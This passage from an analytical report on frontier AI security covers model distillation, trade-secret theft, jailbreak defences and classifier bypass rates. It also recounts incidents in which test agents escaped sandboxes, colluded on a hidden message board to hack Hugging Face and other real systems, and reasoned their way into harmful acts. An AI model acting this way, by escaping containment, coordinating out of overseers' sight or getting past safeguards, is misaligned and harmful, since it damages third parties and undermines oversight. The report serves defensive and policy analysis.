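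O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them. When a model works on its own, the trace is often the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, and someone who can read it may stop the model before it deletes a database. OpenAI can still monitor the trace, but it doesn't know what each customer wanted the model to do.

Hiding a model's reasoning traces deprives customers of information and may protect the model only partially. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from the question, the answer and any summary, without the original traces. Student models trained on these reconstructions reasoned substantially better. Hiding traces makes distillation less efficient, but a student model can still learn something from any answer that is useful to a customer.

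### Is distillation theft?

Distillation is a normal part of AI development. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI director, told a Senate committee that companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Google does with Gemini Flash, and that academics often use other companies' models for distillation. The dispute is about distilling a model without its developer's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

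The case for calling unauthorized distillation theft is that distillers deliberately take something valuable that the owner has refused to sell. Paying for each answer doesn't change this, just as buying a cinema ticket doesn't entitle someone to record the film. Distillers' use of false names and thousands of accounts also suggests that they knew the provider would say no.

On the other side, the provider still has its model and was paid for its answers. People have long learned from competitors' products, and it is legal to buy a rival's car and take it apart. AI companies also trained their own models on writing by millions of people who had not agreed to it, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. A company that considers training on people's writing without their consent fair needs to explain why others may not train on its chatbot's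 answers.

US law gives providers several possible claims, none of them a perfect fit:

- **Contract.** Breaking the terms of use is the clearest wrong. But the provider has to identify the customer, prove how much it lost, and collect the money from a company that may have no assets in the United States.
- **Copyright.** American courts require a human author, so a model's raw answers probably have no copyright. OpenAI's terms also give the customer whatever rights OpenAI has in them.
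- **Trade secrets.** Federal law expressly permits reverse engineering but forbids getting secrets through "misrepresentation", which might cover false accounts. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that copying a huge number of insurance quotes with a program could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider could argue that its answers are similar.
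- **Computer crime.** In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who may open a file doesn't break the main federal hacking law by using it for a forbidden purpose. Breaking the terms of use is therefore unlikely to be enough. Stolen keys and credit cards are crimes whatever the thief does with them.

The government has other options that don't require it to show that anyone stole anything. The legal journal Just Security argues that the reason to act is to keep frontier capabilities out of China's military and intelligence systems. In April the White House promised to share information with companies and help them coordinate, which Lawfare found underwhelming. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that US officials were threatening sanctions by July, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought distillation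 would need a technical solution.

"Model theft" is a misleading name for distillation, because the student model has different weights, may have a different architecture, and usually performs worse. The basic wrong is better described as breach of contract, plus fraud if the distiller lied about who it was. The distinction affects reporting under the EU Code, whose definition of exfiltration doesn't seem to cover answers that the provider sent to a customer. A provider that discovered a distillation campaign would therefore probably not have to report it within five days.

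Some cases are harder to judge. A graduate student who trains a small model on 5,000 of Claude's answers to sort medical records has distilled Claude but is barely competing with Anthropic. A company that trains on public web pages will pick up some chatbot answers without seeking them, as DeepSeek says it did. A company that buys transcripts from willing users may never have accepted the provider's terms at all. The provider might have a claim against the users who sold them, but only if it could identify them.

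### Secrets that people carry in their heads

A rival can also take a company's algorithmic insights, such as a more efficient way of training a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company that stole a year's worth of a rival's insights could gain about as much as it would from having nearly three times as many chips.

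The defences that work for weights do little to protect training methods. Limiting outgoing data to 1.25 gigabytes a day can slow the theft of a terabyte file, but a description of a new method might take up only two kilobytes, well under the limit. An engineer could also email it, photograph it on a whiteboard or remember it. The same idea exists in code, meeting notes and chat messages, and the company can't isolate all of its researchers.

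The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights, compared with 38 for weights. Experts consulted for the study thought even amateurs had a good chance of success through human spying and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures. Some of the worst leaks need no attacker, because researchers like to talk about their work and may give away too much at a conference or over dinner.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, aimed at the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights.

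| Level | Main measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Basic security and good industry practice | Small |
| ISL3 | Documents graded by sensitivity, a programme against insider threats, separate networks, checks on suppliers | Noticeable, but manageable for an ordinary company |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated and shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Severe, and some measures may need government help |

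These measures are needed in addition to security for the weights, partly because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. But the two security levels can differ. A company might defend its weights against intelligence agencies at level 4 and keep its insights at level 2 if it thinks spies are more likely to want the weights. The study sets out what a company would probably need to protect a particular secret from a particular attacker, but doesn't recommend a level for anyone.

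From ISL2 upwards, the main principle is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and computer only the knowledge they need. Suppose 40 researchers know a complete training method and each has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that it leaks that year is 55 percent. If the company splits the method into four parts, each known to ten researchers, the chance that all four parts leak falls to about 0.1 percent. The chance that at least one part leaks is still 55 percent, so splitting the method works only if the parts are of little use separately. Compartmentalisation also can't divide an insight that fits into one sentence.

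Secrecy between teams slows research. Researchers can't spot mistakes in experiments they never see, and two teams may spend months on the same problem. According to the study, this conflict between secrecy and progress is likely to be sharper for insights than for weights, since protecting what people know means restricting what they can discuss. A company that depends on new ideas could lose more from strict secrecy than from an occasional leak, particularly if rivals would have found the same method within a few months. Strict compartments make the most sense for the few insights that would take others years to discover or that would make dangerous abilities easier to build.

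### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to his personal cloud account in May 2022. Over about a year he took more than two thousand pages about Google's AI supercomputers, including the design of their chips and the software that lets thousands of chips work together. According to the US indictment, he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and saved it as PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another.

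According to the indictment, a colleague also scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while he was in China, to make him appear to be at work. Google noticed a further batch of uploads in December 2023. Ding said he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched his earlier activity and found the other uploads only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company.

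In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each trade-secret count up to 10. To convict him of espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The prosecution's evidence included his application to a talent programme backed by the city of Shanghai.

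Ding took no model weights, and some of what he took, such as chip designs, hardly counts as "algorithmic" insight. But encrypting files and limiting large transfers are not enough to prevent thefts like his, because he could already read the documents and they were small. Tighter limits on which documents he could open would have reduced the loss. An alert on his first uploads might have stopped the theft in 2022, and a badge that worked only with its owner's fingerprint would have exposed his absence.

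Prosecutors could make a case against Ding because he left copies. An engineer who takes no files but remembers what worked is much harder to prosecute. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and she is entitled to use her general skill in the new job. She isn't allowed to disclose her old employer's secrets, but it may be impossible to prove that an idea came from her memory when her new colleagues could have thought of it themselves.

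## Circumvention of safety measures

Circumvention means getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. It doesn't involve stealing the weights or anyone's password, and the person doing it may be a paying customer with permission to use the model. In contrast, the members of the Discord group that reached Claude Mythos Preview had no permission to use the model but, by their own account, asked it for nothing forbidden.

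A model can also give dangerous help without anyone circumventing its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of the institute's tests, describes models that answered some malicious requests as soon as testers asked, because the models' safeguards had a gap.

### Three settings

Most circumvention happens through hosted access, where the user tries to jailbreak the model with a prompt. A narrow jailbreak works for one kind of request, while a universal one works for most forbidden requests in a field such as biological weapons.

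If a provider lets customers train their own version of a hosted model, a customer can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The new version still runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can check the training examples, test the customised model and keep its usual filters running.

When someone runs a model's weights on their own computer, the only safeguard is the model's trained refusals, and UK AISI found that basic techniques easily remove them. Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the group that attacks AI systems to test them), estimated in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

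| Setting | What the user can change | Provider's filters | Account to ban | Later repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading a hosted model | The prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customising a hosted model | The prompts and, within limits, the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running weights one holds | Everything | Only if the user installs them | No | Only if the user accepts them |

Filters and bans work only when users reach the model through the provider's servers, so they don't apply to someone who runs the weights themselves.

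### How the layers work together

Safeguards on a hosted model can block access to substantial capabilities. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, where the designers had deliberately left no way in.

GPT-6 Astra is trained to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. But the model still failed to refuse about one in twelve, which is too many for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself.

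Classifiers are separate programs that screen questions and answers to catch harmful content the model lets through. Other software looks for patterns across conversations, since a request that seems harmless on its own may look suspicious alongside earlier ones. If an account seems risky, OpenAI has the model refuse a wider range of requests from it and can also close the account.

Some customers need help that safety measures normally block for legitimate work, such as testing a bank's cyber defences. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Giving vetted users separate access makes it easier to keep strict limits on everyone else.

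The last layer of protection is repairing the others when they fail. In October 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the biological classifiers switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, which earlier models had refused. SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. The updated model refused every request in that test, even without the classifiers. Versions with all the safeguards had refused throughout, so the other layers had compensated for the one that failed.

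### A thousand attempts

If each attempt to get past all the safeguards has a 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000). If the provider bans the attacker's account after 10 attempts, the chance falls to 1 percent.

But the 1 percent chance is per account. An attacker with 100 accounts gets 1,000 attempts, which brings the chance back to 63 percent, and with 500 accounts it is over 99 percent. At least one of the distillers' resellers allegedly had far more than 500 accounts. A ban therefore works well against an impulsive individual, but it works against an organised group only if the provider can recognise the group's next account.

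The 0.1 percent may also be wrong. A provider could get that figure by multiplying the miss rates of three filters that each miss 10 percent of attacks, but this is correct only if the filters fail independently. If every attack that gets past one filter also gets past the other two, 10 percent of attacks get through, and the attacker has a 65 percent chance of success before the ban at the tenth attempt.

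*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic study, measured how often a sample of attacks worked as the researchers added layers of protection. The success rate was about 16 percent against a model with no safety training and 14 percent against one trained to refuse harmful requests. Adding a classifier to screen the questions cut the rate to 2 percent, and adding a second to screen the answers cut it to 0.5 percent.

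Filters that work differently are less likely to fail together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined an ordinary classifier, which reads the conversation, with a "probe", a program that reads the protected model's internal activity and needs very little compute. The errors of the classifier and the probe were more independent of each other than those of two ordinary classifiers. The combination also stopped more attacks than the two ordinary classifiers and took less compute to run.

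The calculation gives every attempt the same chance of success, but a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, and anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it or publish it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that accounts for some of this. Automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a given number of attacks. That is a better measure than an average refusal rate, because an attacker may need only one success.

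### How long experts need

By late 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. In two systems released six months apart, its experts took 10 minutes to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in one and more than 7 hours in the other. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

Biology is among the best-defended subjects. Davies said that getting past safeguards typically took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Cyber safeguards seem to have improved since then. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that his team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the institute, possibly in the same test, found a universal jailbreak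 for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the public versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026 without telling the companies. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators got usable plans for a bombing or an attack on the power grid from all four, in under 12 hours each. The safeguards reacted, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. They didn't need the models' rarest abilities, so their success is less relevant to biological weapons than to crimes for which companies have built weaker filters.

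### What the filters cost

Anthropic's researchers have published unusually full figures for their classifiers. In their trials, outsiders competed for rewards by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. They compared four systems:

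| System | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Real requests blocked | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, which judged questions and answers separately | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that judged each answer together with its question | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small classifier that passed suspicious cases to a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
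| A probe that passed suspicious cases to a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the saving in computing. The probe checks all traffic and sends only about 5.5 percent of it to the classifier, which needs more computing. Anthropic's 2025 system added 23 percent to the computing needed to run a model. If the earlier system in the table added about as much, the final one adds less than 1 percent. Providers can no longer easily argue that good filters are too expensive.

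In a month-long trial on real traffic, researchers found that the final system would have blocked one request in 2,000. Some of those requests may have been dangerous, but at 100 million requests a day, the system would block 50,000, most of them probably from honest people.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, people found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. But at the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 such flaws on average, with a 12 percent chance of one or none. The final system's results are even closer to those of the two middle systems.

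Bounty participants may also not be the best attackers. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A successful jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate. When the Anthropic researchers used two disguises of the kind attackers rely on, Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that a better disguise could reduce accuracy less.

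### The argument over Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 after a public bounty that drew about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work. According to SC Media, participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after launch and that Anthropic denied it. But Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) states that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

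A separate bypass resulted in the model's removal from the market. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their report led the US government to issue its order of 12 June.

Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. It had deliberately set the classifiers to block some probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", and the Amazon technique had unlocked only requests within this margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the incident, but its claim was specific and the government could check it by running the other models. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June.

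Both sides can be right. The safeguard failed to stop something Anthropic had set it to block, but this probably gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. A company that advertises very strict filters should expect people to report every failure, including the harmless ones.

Anthropic made the filters stricter again by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more ordinary coding and debugging. When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic said that false alarms had fallen below the level at Fable 5's launch. It also reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which does not rule out less severe ones.

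The word "critical" comes from a draft scale that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic says the scale runs from 0 to 4 and depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could find the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0. Getting a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone had published it, but would score 0 today.

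This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first. It would have helped in June, when officials had no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a disaster. But the companies that wrote the scale will also apply it to their own products, and "existing tools" include their competitors' models. If every company's model could do something dangerous, a jailbreak that unlocked that ability in one more model might score 0.

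### Safeguards that survive in open weights

Open-weight providers can't use most of these layers, so researchers have tried to build into the weights safeguards that further training won't remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes simulating an attacker's retraining while training the model, and reports that the resulting safeguards withstood hundreds of retraining steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then showed that small changes to the attack could defeat such defences.

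The attacker has a large advantage here because the provider has to finish the defence before publishing the weights, while the attacker can keep trying variations on his own machine. In the example of the thousand attempts, nobody would ban him after the first ten.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt, so the method hinders a novice more than someone who already has the right papers.

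UK AISI calls this early evidence and considers it unclear how precise the filtering can be. Filtering will probably work less well for hacking than for biology, because much of a model's ability to attack software is ordinary programming skill, which no provider wants to leave out.

### Real misuse

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believes worked for the Chinese state, using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic reports in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the group had about 30 targets and succeeded against a few, with Claude doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers hid the purpose of the work from Claude, partly by posing as a legitimate security company.

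Each request could look like routine security testing, so a filter that judged single messages had little evidence of an attack. Anthropic spent about ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts and warning the victims. Claude also hindered the attackers by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing them. Providers should not rely on this weakness as models improve.

Microsoft accused the group Storm-2139 of using stolen customer logins and bypassing AI models' safety measures. Banning a stolen account cuts off the customer who owns it, and the group can switch to another.

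Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups have used AI tools in real cyberattacks. This evidence comes from AI companies' own analyses, which cover only the misuse each company detects on its own servers. Nobody has comparable records for open-weight models, so the known cases can't show whether criminals use open-weight or closed models more.

### Who is responsible?

The EU's Code puts circumvention under safety and theft under security. There is a good case for putting circumvention under security too, because its adversaries adapt and providers respond as they would to hackers, with bounties, mock attacks and urgent fixes.

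An intruder who exploits an ordinary software flaw makes a program do something nobody wanted it to do, whereas a model that finds holes in code is doing what many customers pay for, and the same answer can help a defender or a thief. A security team can't settle how much of this help to offer, or how many honest users to turn away, by fixing bugs, so the people who approve the launch should answer for that decision. The Code's choice seems right, provided companies don't treat "safety" as a test they pass once before launch.

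The person who uses a jailbreak to commit a crime is responsible for the crime. It is harder to say how much blame the provider shares, since testers have broken every system UK AISI examined and no provider can promise to stop every attack. But the institute found that more capable models were hardly any more robust, with capability explaining only about 10 percent of the variation. It concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. If a provider's model can be jailbroken in ten minutes when a competitor's takes seven hours, the provider should have to justify its choice to put less effort into defending it.

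Customisation can shift some of the responsibility to the company that modifies the model. Under EU law, that company may become the provider of the modified version, and the *Code of Practice* then limits its transparency duties to what it changed. If a hospital's contractor trains away a model's refusals, the contractor should be responsible for that, though the original provider should still be responsible for offering a customisation service without checks.

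Anyone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model is responsible for what they do with it, but the provider published the weights knowing that removal would be easy. The provider can't fairly rely on refusals trained into the model as its main protection against a catastrophe, so it has to decide whether the model would be acceptable without them.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to an attack. Governments matter because safeguards mainly delay misuse. Any given AI capability becomes cheaper to build every year, and eventually somebody will offer it without filters. UK AISI calls the time before that happens an "adaptation buffer". A provider can lengthen it by making jailbreaks slow and expensive, but hospitals and power companies have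 to use the time to repair their systems.

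## When the model itself breaks out

A jailbreak requires a person who wants the model to misbehave. But in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without anyone asking them to. Recital 115 doesn't mention models that go beyond their bounds without a human attacker or careless employee involved.

The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks by sending commands to a computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these commands run in an isolated sandbox. The weights are on the machines that run the model. A model can therefore break out of its sandbox, meaning that its commands reach computers they shouldn't, without its weights moving.

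In self-exfiltration, the model moves its own weights out of secure storage without permission. A copy could then run on chips the provider doesn't control. After a sandbox escape, by contrast, the provider can still shut down the servers that run the model, although programs the model has planted elsewhere may keep running. An agent might copy its weights to a faster machine just to finish a task, without any wish for freedom.

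Some cases only look like self-exfiltration. If an engineer tells an agent to back up the weights and it mistakenly puts the copy in a public folder, that is an accidental leak, because the agent had permission to move the file. If an intruder takes over the agent and orders it to send him the weights, the intruder has used the agent to steal them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that are in the versions its customers use. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

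The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and that service was connected. Agents found ways to leave messages for one another there and to reach the internet through it. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
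| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, a team at OpenAI notices some of the activity |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package service |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | The package service fails; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
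| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' involvement |

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew whose model had attacked it. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion. Staff then tried to use commercial models to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

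Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine, according to OpenAI's report. They took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. Less than 13 hours after their first command on one server, they had administrator-level access in several clusters. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. Such tampering would have put everyone who downloads those models at risk.

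The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached credentials for some of its cloud services. OpenAI's summary describes no transfer of model weights, but doesn't explicitly rule one out. By 23 July the company had locked down the research model's weights. It later moved them to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. A careful company would take these precautions even if no weights had been copied out, so they aren't evidence that any were.

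### What remains disputed

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI (2026) had first said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers they had got by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

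If the investigators are right, removing impossible tasks might have prevented the attack, but hiding the answers better would not have. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI should have known. Its first statement credited its own security team with discovering the activity, but Hugging Face had caught and disclosed the break-in three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Poor monitoring is only part of the explanation, because the June alert worked and responders traced it to agents using the package service as a message board, yet the test continued. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the importance of the message board in July.

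Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell how clearly OpenAI told the agents what was off limits.

The outside investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they say are often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removals. They did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, so the account of that attack depends on the company's word.

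### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations across six of those runs. The earliest incidents happened in April.

These models did not need to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They were supposed to break into fictional companies, but they used basic techniques to break into real ones. Anthropic says that Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape in any of these cases.

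Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but carried on, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published one. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so it was available. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

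At first, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed security failures as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm for a narrow goal. The later account is more convincing because a wrong network setting explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company, but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real.

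Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, and wants companies to log such cases and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

### Was it foreseeable?

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, argues that the details would have been hard to predict but the models' ability to carry out such an attack was no surprise. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had consistently taken over a simulated corporate network, which the institute estimated would take human experts several working days. In another company's test, GPT-5.6 Sol had found unknown flaws in widely used software.

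Those results showed that the models could break in, not that they would do so unasked. But Epoch AI also mentions a model that tried to get into the testing system itself after UK AISI accidentally gave it an impossible task. The behavior of OpenAI's own agents in May and June was a stronger warning. OpenAI's investigation later found that agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, so even the target was not entirely new. By the end of June, OpenAI had enough evidence to expect another breakout, even if it could not have predicted the target.

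### Leak, release, attack or something new?

The four questions about intent, access, possession and reversibility give different answers for a sandbox escape and for self-exfiltration.

| Question | Sandbox escape | Self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend it? | No person did, though the model acted towards a goal | No person did, though the model acted towards a goal |
| Legitimate access? | To the test environment, but not to the systems beyond it | Possibly to machines near the weights, but not to move them |
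| What does the recipient hold? | Any data or credentials the model passed on, but no weights | The weights, if someone controls the machine they reach |
| Can the provider undo it? | It can stop the model, but can't reliably recall copied data | Only if it can find and delete every copy |

Neither event is an unauthorised release, because no employee or partner handed the model over. Anthropic's open connection was an honest mistake, like the public folder in the earlier example, but it was not accidental leakage, because it did not expose the weights to outsiders. It exposed other companies to the model.

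For Hugging Face, the July incident was a cyberattack, and it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and report a crime, as it would have after an attack by a gang. Willison (2026) calls the attack accidental in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Criminal hacking laws generally require intent, so they fit the case badly. A negligence claim fits better, because OpenAI chose to run the models without their usual safeguards and resumed the tests after a serious warning.

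A company should plan separately for unauthorised action by a model, since there may be no outsider to keep out or employee to train. The victim should still treat the action as an attack, and the provider should be held responsible for it. If the model's weights leave the provider's systems, the provider should respond as it would to a theft, because an outsider may now be able to run the model.

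### The model as an insider

The EU's Code counts AI systems among insider threats, which makes sense because an agent starts inside the company's network, often with a login and permission to run code. A firewall designed to keep outsiders out does as little to stop it as it does to stop a dishonest engineer. Anthropic now lists its own models "hacking out" of its systems as a risk, alongside the theft of weights.

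Much of an insider-threat programme doesn't apply to a model, which has no criminal record to check, has no salary to lose and can't go to prison. Testing a model's behaviour before giving it access partly substitutes for a background check. But as Mythos 5 shows, a model may act differently when it thinks it is in a simulation than when it knows its actions are real.

When the model itself is the threat, a second approval has to come from a person or from a separate system that the agents can't influence, because two agents built on the same model may share the same faults. In the July incident, an agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation.

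In other respects, a model is easier to supervise than an employee. The company can read its written reasoning, replay the same situation thousands of times and stop every copy on its servers at once. OpenAI says its current monitoring of that reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying the incident, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test. The Code's classification helps companies decide what a model may access and who monitors it, but they need other methods to decide whether to trust the model.

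### Containing a model under test

Most of the measures that would have helped are ordinary security practices, such as sealing the test environment and checking for indirect routes out of it as well as direct ones. OpenAI had blocked its sandboxes' direct connections to the internet, but they could still reach it through another service. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster.

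Anthropic asks outside testers to verify the sandbox's isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers should confirm that every task is solvable and state the limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, when the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false.

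An agent should have no standing credentials, which are logins that keep working even when its current task doesn't need them. OpenAI had given many test runs the same login to the package service, which agents used to set up their first message board. Anthropic now wants testers to keep model access keys outside the sandbox. It has also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights.

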